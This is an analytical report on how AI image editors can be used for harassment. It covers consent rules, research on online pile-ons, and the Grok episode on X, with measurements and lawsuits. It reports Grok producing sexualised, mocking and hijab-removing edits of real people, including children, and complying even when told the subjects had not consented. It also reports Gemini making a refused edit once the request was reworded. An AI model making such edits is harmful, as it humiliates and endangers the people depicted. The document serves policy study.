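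WITNESS limits its presumption to sexual content, so it wouldn't stop the pupil. Skeadas and colleagues argue more broadly that fabricating someone's likeness without permission violates that person's autonomy whether or not the result is sexual, and that AI systems shouldn't do it without explicit consent. One of their examples is a picture of a woman without the hijab she normally wears. A nudity rule wouldn't cover it, and a motive test might allow it if the user were only curious, but she never agreed to be seen that way.

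The philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that a fake can wrong someone even if it harms nobody. In his example, A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount. B gets only what A owed him, but he still wrongs A by making a decision that was A's to make. Kirkpatrick thinks an AI fake does something similar by using a person's face as raw material without authority. Labelling the fake doesn't make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't. His argument therefore covers the headscarf edit that somebody posts with an AI label and a laughing caption.

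Kirkpatrick distinguishes depiction from simulation to avoid banning too much. In his view, people don't need consent to take a stranger's photo to a hairdresser, paint a celebrity in oils or draw a crude caricature of a politician. He argues that the painter and the cartoonist interpret a person through their own skill, while an algorithm processes the person's features to manufacture a performance.

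This distinction is less convincing for harassment. If one classmate draws a cruel caricature by hand and another makes an equally cruel one with an image editor, the target has much the same complaint against both. Kirkpatrick can say that the drawing is wrong because of the harm it causes, but then the harm explains most of what is wrong with the AI version too. His argument also fits some edits better than others. Adding tears makes a woman appear to do something she didn't do, whereas adding weight attributes no action to her. He also concedes that some readers won't share his intuition about fakes nobody else ever sees, and that his account isn't meant to persuade them.

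### Systems that let people control their likeness

A consent rule needs a way to find out who has agreed. OpenAI's Sora had one of the more developed systems when Skeadas and colleagues described it in early 2026. To use its "cameo" feature, people recorded themselves and opted in. They could then choose who could make videos of them, and withdraw permission at any time. Skeadas and colleagues thought the principle was sound, but noted that gaps in enforcement appeared soon after launch.

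A recording connects a face to an account, which is most of what an image editor would need. If the face in an uploaded photo matched the user's own recording, the system could let the patient see themselves heavier without asking about the medicine. Someone might fool the check with a fake recording, but that takes more effort than typing "this is me". Sora's rule for photos of family and friends relies on the user's word.

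StopNCII, which Meta and other companies use, helps people whose intimate images are already circulating. It relies on hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known image, so it can't recognise a new edit. For new fakes, Skeadas and colleagues suggest that Meta could pilot a scheme in which people register their facial features so that the platform can flag unauthorised uses. They worry about this because people would have to hand over facial data to protect themselves, and because facial recognition makes more false matches for some marginalised groups. They want any such scheme to be voluntary, limited to preventing abuse, and open to independent checks for bias.

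The effect of such a system depends mainly on how the editor treats people who never register. If it refuses to alter them, it protects the woman in the news, but it also refuses to alter any passer-by in a holiday photo. If it allows edits of them, as OpenAI's opt-out list does with public figures, a private individual has to register before anyone has a reason to attack her, which few people will do.

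Registration also raises the question of what a person has agreed to. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can consent to an initial use of their data but can't meaningfully consent to all the outputs it might make possible. A man who lets his friends use his face may expect a picture of himself as an astronaut but be horrified by one of himself at his father's funeral. Asking him to approve each picture would solve this problem, but it would require a great many notifications.

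### Satire, news and family albums

A consent rule without exceptions would block many edits that almost nobody wants to stop. A newspaper couldn't brighten a photo of a minister leaving court unless the minister agreed. A bride couldn't open one bridesmaid's eyes in a group photo without asking her, and perhaps everyone else in it. Parents can consent for a baby, but it's unclear who could consent to repairing a torn photo of a great-grandfather.

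Skeadas and colleagues say their rule preserves artistic expression because people can still depict fictional characters. But this doesn't help a cartoonist who wants to mock a real prime minister. WITNESS avoids much of the problem by treating satire as a separate category, provided it doesn't sexualise an identifiable person. However, deciding whether a picture is satire usually means judging its maker's purpose, so the exception makes purpose part of the test again.

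British peers faced this difficulty when they debated whether people who make sexual deepfakes should have a defence of "reasonable excuse". In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), Baroness Cash, a self-described lifelong defender of free speech, had some sympathy with the view that free-expression law required the defence, but she was concerned that the government had drafted it too broadly. Another speaker quoted on Parallel Parliament wanted an assurance that no court would accept a claim of artistic purpose.

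Supporters of consent can reasonably reply to critics who say they have merely moved the question of motive that they have also changed who must answer it. A consent rule with exceptions requires the maker to justify the picture, whereas an intent test requires the target's side to show that the maker meant harm. That is a real improvement in a courtroom, where someone can challenge the justification, but it helps less in an image editor, where the maker can type "satire" and nobody is there to challenge it.

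A narrower rule, under which the editor required consent only for changes to a real person's body, dress or religious clothing, would need fewer exceptions. It would not apply to changes in lighting or backgrounds or to repairs of damaged photos, so the bride, the newspaper and the great-grandfather's descendants could still make their edits. Religious clothing should be named separately because removing it may expose nothing that a nudity rule covers. In another comment to the Oversight Board, Stacey Kelly-Maher cites a WIRED estimate that 5% of Grok's images showed women stripped of religious or cultural clothing or made to wear it.

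This rule also avoids the insult Joanne Jang objected to. It would treat making someone thinner the same as making them heavier, and adding a headscarf the same as removing one, so a refusal wouldn't imply that any of these traits is shameful. The instruction and the photo would usually be enough to show that the rule applied, and the system would then only need to establish whether the person had agreed.

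The rule would still miss the tears, the junk food and the house with the green door, and it would wrongly refuse the make-up artist with a publicity photo and a cartoonist who wanted to dress the prime minister as a baby. An exception for people who hold public office would help the cartoonist, and a system with web search could apply it more reliably than a vaguer exception for public figures. The woman in the news holds no office, so she would still be protected. The brother of the man with the clown costume could approve the edit from his own phone, but that would spoil the surprise.

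## What research on pile-ons says about where the harm lies

Content-based, context-based and consent rules all judge one request at a time. That suits the clown costume, because one man makes one picture. In a pile-on, a thousand people may make one picture each, and each picture may do little harm by itself. If most of the harm comes from the pictures combined, an image editor could respond sensibly to every request and still help a crowd overwhelm somebody.

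Bloom and Jordan (2018), in *Are We All 'Harmless Torturers' Now?*, retell a similar case that the philosopher Derek Parfit invented in the 1980s. In their version, a dial gives a stranger electric shocks. Each person who turns it increases the shock by too little for the stranger to notice, but after hundreds of turns he is screaming. Bloom and Jordan think people do much the same on social media when they add one joke or one "like" to a thousand others. The comparison isn't exact, since most people would notice even a single mocking picture of themselves, and the thousandth may hurt less than the tenth. But it does explain how a crowd can do something terrible even though each person's part seems minor.

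### How an accusation becomes a pile-on

In 2021, Alice Marwick, a communication researcher at the University of North Carolina, published a study of how such crowds form. She interviewed 28 people who had experienced online harassment and nine who worked in trust and safety, the part of a social media company that deals with abuse. From these interviews and earlier research, she built a model of what she calls morally motivated networked harassment. "Networked" means that the harassment comes from a loosely connected group of people rather than one persistent enemy.

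A pile-on starts with an accusation that the target has broken a community's moral rule. Often an account with a large following, which Marwick calls the amplifier, repeats the accusation. Its followers then send the target insults, mockery and sometimes threats, each on their own initiative. By doing so, they show one another that they hold the right values. The target often becomes anxious or depressed and posts less, or avoids the subject that led to the accusation.

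Nicole (a pseudonym), one of Marwick's interviewees, campaigns against the hatred of fat bodies and had asked her readers to fund her work. After a hostile blog wrote about this, she received hundreds of messages a day calling her fat and disgusting. Members of a Reddit forum tried to calculate how many hours she worked and what she ate. They had convinced themselves that they were exposing someone who promoted ill health and perhaps swindled her supporters.

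The accusation against Nicole was partly about money, but the insults were about her weight. Marwick found that traits such as gender and religion often become "attack vectors" even when they are unrelated to the accusation. A Muslim interviewee noticed more abuse whenever their profile mentioned their religion. This may be why a crowd angry about a woman's politics would ask an image editor to remove her headscarf. The request would mention the headscarf but not her politics, so it would contain very little evidence of the motive.

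Harassment rules usually assume that one person repeatedly torments another. Another interviewee, Adrienne, said Twitter's staff might recognise harassment if one person sent her fifty insults, but usually one account posts a single insult and fifty of its followers each send their own. Such a pile-on escapes the rules because no one person has done anything repeatedly. A third woman found that someone had posted a selfie of her on a school gossip site. This didn't fit the legal definitions either, because it had happened once and might have been a joke. Marwick wants platforms to focus more on amplifiers, and Meta, for one, has a rule about mass harassment.

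Amplifiers are hard to catch with rules about individual posts. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, calls what they do "stochastic harassment", because they make attacks likely without taking part. ADL's *The Reality of How Harassment Spreads on Twitter* gives an example from December 2022, when three members of Twitter's safety council publicly resigned. Two accounts with large followings linked them to child abuse material on the site. Neither account threatened anyone, but other users then sent the three a flurry of abuse and threats.

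Most edited pictures in a pile-on would belong to the mass response, but a picture can also be the accusation. Marwick describes false material that people circulated about Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games, including a made-up post in which she seemed to show off a pair of thousand-dollar shoes. No sensible content-based rule forbids a picture of shoes. If a fake like that starts a pile-on, much of the harm traces back to one picture, and a company that only counted pictures would detect the pile-on but not what started it.

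### What targets and onlookers report

ADL's *The Trolls are Organized and Everyone's a Target* (2019) draws on 15 in-depth interviews with people who were not famous. One was an academic who received hundreds of harassing messages after the news site Breitbart criticised her scholarly essay about masculinity. The harassment lasted nine months. Interviewees complained that they could report only one item at a time and then had to wait weeks for an answer. The report also describes a composite character, a writer, who cannot block all the accounts in a pile-on at once. Part of the harm is therefore the work of dealing with the messages, and that work grows with their number even if each one is mild.

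The senders in a pile-on may not be hostile. For *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 subscribers to shared Twitter blocklists, which let users block everyone on a list at once, and 14 people whom one of the lists had blocked. They define dogpiling, their word for a pile-on, by the fact that the target ends up feeling vulnerable, even if no sender intended harassment. One subscriber said that a hundred people all wanting to debate her felt overwhelming.

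Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues reached a similar view in *SoK*, a computer security paper. They reviewed more than 150 research papers and news stories and sorted online abuse into seven classes by what an attacker needs to succeed. They put dogpiling in a class called "overloading", along with attacks that knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. An overloading attack forces the target to sort through hundreds of comments or notifications, or prevents them from taking part at all. Vile messages make this worse, but the definition doesn't require them. A thousand kind pictures could also overload someone, though they would probably be less upsetting.

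The same researchers surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries and found that 48% had experienced some kind of online abuse, including 5% who reported sustained harassment or bullying. The survey didn't list pile-ons separately, so it can't show how common they are.

There is better evidence that the number of attackers changes how onlookers see an attack. Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin of Stanford University showed people an offensive post followed by outraged replies, and asked what they thought of one of the repliers. Across six studies with 3,377 participants, people thought worse of the same replier when many others had replied similarly, because they felt sorrier for the person under attack. According to Stanford News (2018), participants saw the mass response as bullying even when its target belonged to a white supremacist organisation. The British Psychological Society describes a later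 set of seven studies with 3,406 participants, in which observers thought it more normal to condemn the offender as outrage grew, but also thought the outrage excessive. So onlookers seem to judge a pile-on by its overall size, and each person in it partly by what the others have done.

In *The Chilling*, Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025) studied how journalists behaved after being attacked on Twitter. They trained a model to sort replies into attacks, support and neutral comments, based on each reply's words and its place in the conversation. Journalists tended to post more slowly after attackers joined in. This fits what Marwick's interviewees said about withdrawing, but it is only a correlation, and journalists may also slow down because a story has ended.

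The people interviewed in this research were few and had chosen to take part, so they can describe what a pile-on is like but not how often one happens. Almost all of the research is about words, and the edited pictures that do appear are mostly extreme. One blocklist subscriber told Jhaver and colleagues that violent doctored photos of herself kept intruding into her thoughts. A Jewish candidate for the US Congress received a picture of herself wearing a yellow star like those the Nazis forced Jews to wear. A single picture like these can do serious harm, and a content-based rule might well have stopped the image editor from making it.

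None of these studies tested what happens when a crowd sends someone hundreds of *mild* pictures. This could be worse than hundreds of mild comments, because people can skim text but take in a picture of their own face at a glance. It could also be less bad, if the pictures become boring with repetition. There is a strong case for worrying about the total when the crowd sends messages, and it is reasonable to guess that the same applies to pictures.

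### A thousand edits of one photo

Suppose a popular account posts a photo of a woman who holds no public office, with an accusation about something she said. Within a day, 1,000 people each upload the photo to the same image editor, ask for one edit, and send her the result. Some of the edits make her heavier, some add tears, and some put a burger in her hand. The requests don't mention the accusation, and none of the pictures breaks a content-based rule.

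The company checks each request, stops any account after 20 edits of real people in a day, and alerts a staff member when 100 accounts have edited the same uploaded photo within a day. The table compares the woman's case with two others. In one, a man makes 50 mild edits of his former partner's photo. In the other, 1,000 fans each put a party hat on a footballer who has just scored a winning goal. The numbers are invented.

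| Safeguard | 1,000 strangers, one edit each | One man, 50 edits | 1,000 fans, one edit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based check on each request | Detects nothing | Detects nothing | Correctly allows all |
| Limit of 20 edits per account | Detects nothing | Stops him after 20 | Correctly allows all |
| Alert at 100 accounts per source photo | Alerts at the 100th | Detects nothing | Alerts at the 100th, wrongly |
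| Consent rule, if the system could check consent | Refuses all 1,000 | Refuses all 50 | Refuses all 1,000 unless the footballer has agreed |

A check on each request can't detect how many pictures the woman receives in total, though a stricter check would reduce the number. Even if it refused nine requests in ten, she would still receive 100 pictures, and the people it refused could ask for a different edit.

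Limits on individual accounts are a popular suggestion. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, announced guidance that goes beyond what the law requires in *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025). For pile-ons, the guidance asks platforms to consider "rate limiting", or capping how much people can post. Ofcom's *Open letter to industry* says this is meant to stop accounts from mass-posting abuse. That would help when a few obsessive people send most of the messages, but not against this crowd. Ofcom also suggests letting users block many accounts at once and make multiple reports, which would spare targets some of the work that ADL's interviewees described. It plans to report on companies' progress in summer 2027.

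Counting edits of the source photo is the only one of the company's three safeguards that detects the crowd. The alert comes only after 100 people have made their pictures, but the company could still prevent the other 900. The crowd could also evade the count fairly easily without meaning to. If people split evenly among four companies' editors, each with the same alert, the woman could receive 400 pictures before all four companies noticed. If they used 20 different photos of her, with 50 accounts editing each one, there would be no alert. The company could match her face instead of the photo, but it would then be running facial recognition on everyone whose picture its users upload.

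A count is also a poor reason to refuse automatically. The 101st person would get a different answer from the first for an identical request, because of what strangers had done. A politician's aides could use 100 accounts to block edits to an embarrassing photo before cartoonists could make any. It seems better for the alert to bring in a person, who can check the news to see whether the crowd is celebrating or jeering. On X, where Grok has edited an enormous number of pictures, many of the threads that would show this are public.

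People who look for propaganda campaigns already count in a similar way. They link accounts that share the same web address, repost the same message or reply at nearly the same time, as *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) explains. In the paper's mathematical model, combining M kinds of behaviour multiplies the detection threshold by 1/√M, so combining four would halve it. An image editor could combine the source photo with the wording and timing of requests. But these methods detect people acting alike, so they could also flag the footballer's fans.

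*High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) points out that a platform that can monitor only a fixed number of accounts will pick out different people depending on whether it counts the abusive messages they receive or measures their share of the total. If the woman receives 50,000 replies that day, the 1,000 pictures are only 2% of them. Somebody with five abusive replies out of ten would rank far above her by share, although she has received 200 times as many abusive replies.

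*Will I Get Hate Speech* (2025) analysed 106,914 Twitter posts with at least one reply and found that 20% had received at least one abusive reply. A measure like this counts a reply only if it is abusive by itself, so it could miss a pile-on made up entirely of mild messages.

A consent rule doesn't depend on counting requests, because it would refuse the first one without any information about the other 999. This is probably the best argument pile-ons give for such a rule.

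### People who think the target deserves it

A purpose test has a different problem with the thousand strangers. If the image editor asked them why they wanted the picture, Marwick's model suggests that many would sincerely answer that they were holding a bad person to account. The system would then have to decide whether the accusation was true, which is hard even for courts with witnesses and several months, and whether mockery by a thousand strangers was a fair punishment.

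Even people who have been harassed can think this way. One whom Marwick interviewed thought that people who marched in white supremacist rallies should be afraid of their employers finding out, but she opposed death threats and publishing home addresses.

Marwick's evidence about harassers' motives is mostly second-hand. She tried and failed to recruit people who had harassed others, possibly because they thought their actions were justified and so didn't count as harassment. Jhaver and colleagues did interview people on the accused side, who had been blocked through a list aimed at supporters of GamerGate, an online movement that claimed to stand for ethics in games journalism and that many news articles portrayed as a hate group. Some said that others had portrayed ordinary disagreement as harassment. A few didn't think online harassment was a real problem, since anyone could block the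 people who bothered them. Some interviewees may well have harassed nobody, because at least at first people were added to the list largely for following certain accounts.

A purpose test could instead rely on what people can foresee, but those who join a pile-on may be bad at foreseeing how it will look as a whole. The Boston Globe's *How viral outrage can backfire* notes that participants in the Stanford experiments who had to write their own outraged reply did not show the sympathy for the offender that onlookers did.

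An editor that counted edits could ask users to reconsider and give them the missing information, for example that 300 people have already altered this photo today. The research therefore supports a context-based rule based on facts about the crowd more than one based on users' own explanations.

### Filtering abuse like spam

Another approach is to filter what reaches the target instead of changing the editor. In her book *The Internet of Garbage*, the technology journalist Sarah Jeong explored treating online abuse like spam. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment*, written with the free-expression group PEN America, explains how this could work. A filter would check incoming posts and messages and quarantine possible abuse in a separate area. The target could look through it, ignore it, or ask a friend to look instead. Either of them could then report a message, block its sender or release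 it from quarantine. Other people could still see the posts, so a mistake by the filter would harm the sender much less than a deletion would.

Some platforms already offer parts of this. By default, Instagram hides comments that contain offensive words, and it lets users temporarily limit interactions from everyone except close friends. TikTok has a mode that hides comments from strangers. Against a thousand mild pictures, filters based on the sender should work much better than filters based on offensive words, since a picture of a woman holding a burger contains no offensive words.

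Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 14 blocklist subscribers, who were mostly pleased with the lists, although they were crude. One subscriber had received hundreds of tweets an hour for about a week, until he installed a blocklist. The lists also blocked people by mistake. One even included the fast-food chain KFC, whose account automatically followed back anyone who followed it. Subscribers thought these mistakes were a minor drawback, but people who copied a list also copied its mistakes, so someone wrongly blocked once could lose contact with the subscribers of several lists. The interviewees were volunteers and may have been more enthusiastic than people who had tried a list and given up.

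Bluesky, a social network, began testing a filter for replies in October 2025. The filter puts replies that seem toxic, off-topic or in bad faith behind an extra click, unless they come from someone the reader follows. Daily reports of anti-social behaviour then fell by about 79%. People rarely report what they haven't seen, so the drop doesn't show how much less abuse people sent or how much better the targets felt. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues, 2026) has since mapped individual blocks and shared blocklists across 34 million Bluesky users. This makes it possible to study blocking on a scale that interviews can't reach, but it doesn't test whether targets are better off.

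Thomas and colleagues explain why abuse is harder to filter than spam. Spammers want money, so cutting off their income removes their reason to continue, but there is no equivalent defence against people driven by anger or ideology. People also agree much more about what counts as spam than about what counts as abuse. And a single post can bring a flood of abuse to someone who was previously at little risk and had no reason to set up a filter.

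A filter on the target's side can reduce overload, but it does much less to reduce humiliation. The woman no longer has to see the burger pictures, but her employer, her cousins and the rest of the crowd still can. One of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed avoided blocklists because he wanted early warning of what his harassers were planning. Similarly, if one of the thousand pictures starts to circulate as a real photograph, a woman with a good filter may find out later than everyone else.

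## Grok on X: what a rule about pictures caught and missed

The crowd in the burger example had to send the woman its pictures, but on X anyone could tag Grok under a woman's post and Grok would send the picture for them. People used it this way on a very large scale in late December 2025 and early January 2026, until X banned some kinds of picture. The episode is therefore a fairly good test of how much harassment a list of forbidden pictures can stop.

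### Two weeks of edits in public

According to Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025), X's mobile app had let users edit strangers' photos with Grok since at least April 2025, through a menu that appeared when they pressed and held an image. In December the website added a more noticeable "Edit image" button that worked on anyone's pictures. X gave users no setting to turn it off for their own pictures.

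*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests to put women in bikinis increased throughout December. On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. Three days later Elon Musk, whose companies own X and Grok, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

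Most posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to another person. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for a picture. The 97.5% doesn't measure abuse, because it includes people asking Grok ordinary questions.

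Some of the threads Bouchaud found began with teenagers posting photos of themselves and asking Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina. Under one post, other users asked for a picture that mocked the girl's weight and people with Down syndrome, a picture of her in an SS uniform, and sexual pictures. Grok made all of them. A ban on editing realistic photos of children, like the one OpenAI launched with in 2025, would have stopped all of these edits, including the harmless ballerina picture. If the girl had been 25, a ban on sexual images would still have allowed the mocking picture and the one in the SS uniform.

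Women who objected sometimes attracted more edits. Samantha Smith posted about a picture in which Grok had removed her clothes, and Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) reports that other users then asked Grok for more pictures of her. She told the BBC that "it looked like me and it felt like me". The British MP Jess Asato condemned the edits on 6 January. Around 11 January, users began asking for similar images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

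This fits the research on pile-ons, in which the target's behaviour becomes the excuse for more abuse. It also meant X had evidence that most image editors never get. On 5 January one woman posted that she had not given permission for a sexualised picture of herself and wanted it deleted, so anyone applying a consent rule to the next request about her would have had her written refusal.

### Why the estimates differ

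Several groups tried to measure the flood of images while it was happening, including the Times, AI Forensics, WIRED, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation.

| Who counted | Pictures examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January; two AI models sorted them and people checked a selection | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
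| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 from 29 December–8 January, with AI-assisted analysis | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65%, or 3 million of an estimated 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December–1 January; a Google model sorted them | Anyone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Tenbarge, for WIRED | 500 from 6–9 January | Women whom an edit had stripped of religious or cultural clothing, or dressed in it | About 5% |

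Much of the gap between 41% and 65% arises because the Times counted only women as subjects. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the pictures with minimal attire showed women, so counting only women would reduce the 53% to about 43%, which is close to the Times figure. The match may be partly luck, since the two samples overlap by only a day and "minimal attire" isn't quite the same as "sexualised".

The Center counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify. The Times describes its own estimate as conservative.

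The Center's figure of 3 million counts sexualized images, not people undressed without their consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that the Center warned it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or established whether anyone had consented. Some of the people pictured may have asked for the images, and some may already have been wearing swimsuits. Still, Grok was making so many images that the total would probably be large even without these cases. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Times estimate works out to about 8,300 an hour over nine days.

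WIRED's 5% figure comes from about 25 of 500 pictures. Even if the 500 were a perfectly random sample, the true share could easily be two percentage points higher or lower. Indian saris and modest Islamic clothing were the most common examples in the category, but it also included Japanese school uniforms and long-sleeved bathing suits from the early twentieth century. So the share of pictures in which somebody removed a hijab must have been smaller than 5%.

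Many of these edits were also sexual. In one that Tenbarge describes, an account with more than 180,000 followers replied to a photo of three women in hijabs and long robes. Grok gave them loose hair and partly see-through party dresses, and people viewed the result more than 700,000 times. A rule against revealing clothing would have caught the dresses but not the hair. The user boasted that Grok "makes Muslim women look normal" and often posted about Muslim men abusing women. His purpose was clear, but the evidence for it was in his other posts.

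### What X changed

X first responded on 3 January by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The warning didn't mention any change in what Grok would draw, and it didn't apply to pictures that were cruel but legal.

On 8 January X limited image requests through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. The limit applied regardless of the target or the picture, but it greatly reduced the numbers. Oh's data, reported by Tenbarge, showed more than 7,700 sexualised images an hour on 7 January and more than 1,500 harmful ones an hour once the limit was in force. AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the ability instead of removing it. The edits of Asato began after the limit, which suggests that the subscription fee didn't deter everyone.

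The rule about pictures came on 14 January. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes X as saying it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users. X also said it would block everyone from generating pictures of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" where that was illegal.

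*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X stopped Grok's account from altering photos of real people this way in every country, while the block on generating such pictures depended on local law. Neither restriction initially covered Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual content in private.

X's rule named garments and applied to real people regardless of who they were or whether they had agreed, so it was very close to a pure content-based rule. The statement did not cover headscarves, body weight, tears or insults. X did promise to remove posts that showed someone nude without their consent, but only after the picture was posted.

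In March 2026, users noticed a setting with more to do with consent, which let them stop Grok from altering a photo as they uploaded it. Social Media Today called it potentially significant. Neither X nor xAI had announced it, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*, so the people who most needed it might never have found it. The setting also leaves the decision to whoever uploads the photo, which works for a woman posting a picture of herself but not for a classmate whose picture the pupil uploads.

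### What still got through

The share of Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics. The drop suggests that X could prevent most of these pictures once it tried. But it is hard to attribute the drop to the new rule, because X announced the rule only on the 14th. X may have introduced filters before announcing them, or the paying subscribers may have been asking for different things.

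After X's announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which X had not named. A rule that gives bikinis as its example leaves room for argument about whether it covers similar garments.

Reuters journalists tested Grok twice after the new curbs, and The Independent carried the results. Grok still made sexualised images in 29 cases in the second round, though at a lower rate than in the first. Reuters couldn't tell whether the fall came from changes to the model, changes to the policy or chance. According to the version LexisNexis carried, Grok's public account was posting much less, but the chatbot still complied when the journalists told it that the people in the photos had not consented or would be humiliated. Those prompts plainly stated the facts needed to apply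 a context-based or consent rule. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the requests that Reuters tried on them.

The best later measurement comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected their whole sample of Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X's changes. Grok made an image they could analyse in 50,041 of these conversations, and about 3% of those contained a sexualised edit of a real person that the user had requested. On the worst day, the share was slightly above 6%.

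The gap between that 3% and the Center's 65% doesn't show that X had nearly solved the problem, because the two figures measure different things. Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests to sexualise a real person, while the Center counted pictures of people in swimwear regardless of how they came about. Fontana and colleagues had no earlier sample of their own to compare with, and they decline to say whether abuse had gone up or down.

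Only 5.2% of the sexualised edits the researchers found involved swimwear, the garment X had used as the example for its rule. Most of the others changed clothing in some other way, and some changed the person's pose or body. The researchers let labellers decide what counted as intimate, and acknowledge that this may have missed kinds of intimacy specific to a culture. An edit that removes a headscarf could easily be missed this way.

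In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a WIRED investigation that found explicit fakes of prominent women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the links the reporters had found.

SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the Guardian gave chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. Grok and ChatGPT removed the hijab on request but refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that a hijab was a head covering, whereas taking off the dress would expose her body. Later in the exchange, it acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair could violate her privacy or religious practice. Gemini at first refused on the grounds that it couldn't alter someone's appearance without consent, but it produced a bareheaded version after the newspaper reworded the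 request. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

No real person was in the test picture, so the edit harmed no one. But the test does show that the systems drew the line at skin. In January, ChatGPT's reply to Reuters had been that changing someone's clothing or appearance without consent broke ethical and privacy guidelines. That reason would also have applied to a hijab. The two tests used different pictures, months apart, but ChatGPT seems to have cited lack of consent while refusing mainly because of what the picture would show.

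### Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in a federal court in California on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her 47-page complaint, which describes what these edits were like for her. Its allegations are unproven.

Al-Khatahtbeh had posted a photo of herself in a fur coat and a hijab. She alleges that several accounts replied by asking Grok for sexual images of her, and that Grok posted them underneath. Some put her in bikinis or lingerie, and one removed her hijab and outfit. Others showed a racial slur and a derogatory word on her forehead. The complaint argues that removing the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" and targeted her religious identity.

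She says she reported the images on about 2 January, and that X hid them from her while everyone else could still see them. If so, X filtered what she saw without her asking, which did nothing about the humiliation. She went to the police the next day. Around 12 January they advised her to make her account private, which would have reduced her own audience. According to the complaint, some of the images were still public on 20 March.

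Her complaint argues that users only asked for the pictures, that Grok made them, and that xAI should have designed it to refuse. The complaint says xAI lacked safeguards that other companies use, such as filters on requests and on finished images. It also points out that she never had a Grok account or accepted xAI's terms, so she was not a party to any promise users made to behave well.

Among other things, she wants the court to order xAI and X to refuse requests to remove clothing from an identifiable real person. A hijab is clothing, so this wording could cover an edit that X's January rule didn't. It wouldn't cover the words on her forehead, because adding them doesn't remove clothing. Her first claim relies on a California law about sexually explicit material, and the hijab and the insults matter to that claim mainly as part of the sexual images. She says the edits attacked her religion,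 but she is asking for a rule about pictures, a ban on removing clothes, which a court can at least order and check.

### How far a longer list would reach

In the published counts, sexualised pictures outnumbered edits of religious or cultural clothing by between eight and thirteen to one. The sexualisation was visible in the finished pictures, and AI Forensics notes that users needed no tricks to get them. A firm ban on sexualising real people, with a check on each finished picture, would have stopped most of the measured abuse. It would also have refused fairly few people asking for edits of themselves, since fewer than 4% of the sexualised edits in the February and March sample came from a request worded as though the user were the person in the photo.

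The flood is also poor evidence against content-based rules, because xAI barely applied one. Its policy at the time banned pornographic depictions, but a bikini picture arguably isn't pornographic. Its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, who argues that xAI had removed its safeguards or never built them. The EU's investigation was still open in December 2026.

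But a count of sexualised pictures leaves out other kinds of harassment. About 7,000 images in the Center's sample didn't meet its definition, and nobody has published a count of how many of them mocked someone's weight, face or disability. The share of harassment that a content-based rule would have missed could therefore be small or quite large. The table takes edits from this episode, assumes that each shows an adult, and shows how much harassment a company could catch by adding to its list.

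| Edit | Did X's January rule cover it? | Could a longer list cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Putting someone in a bikini or underwear | Yes | It already does |
| Putting someone in a leotard | Only if a leotard counts as revealing | Yes, but it would also refuse a gymnastics club making a poster |
| Writing a racial slur on someone's forehead | No | Yes, since software can read the word |
| Putting someone in an SS uniform | No | Yes, but it would also refuse a film's costume designer |
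| Removing a hijab and showing the hair | No | Only if the list names head coverings |
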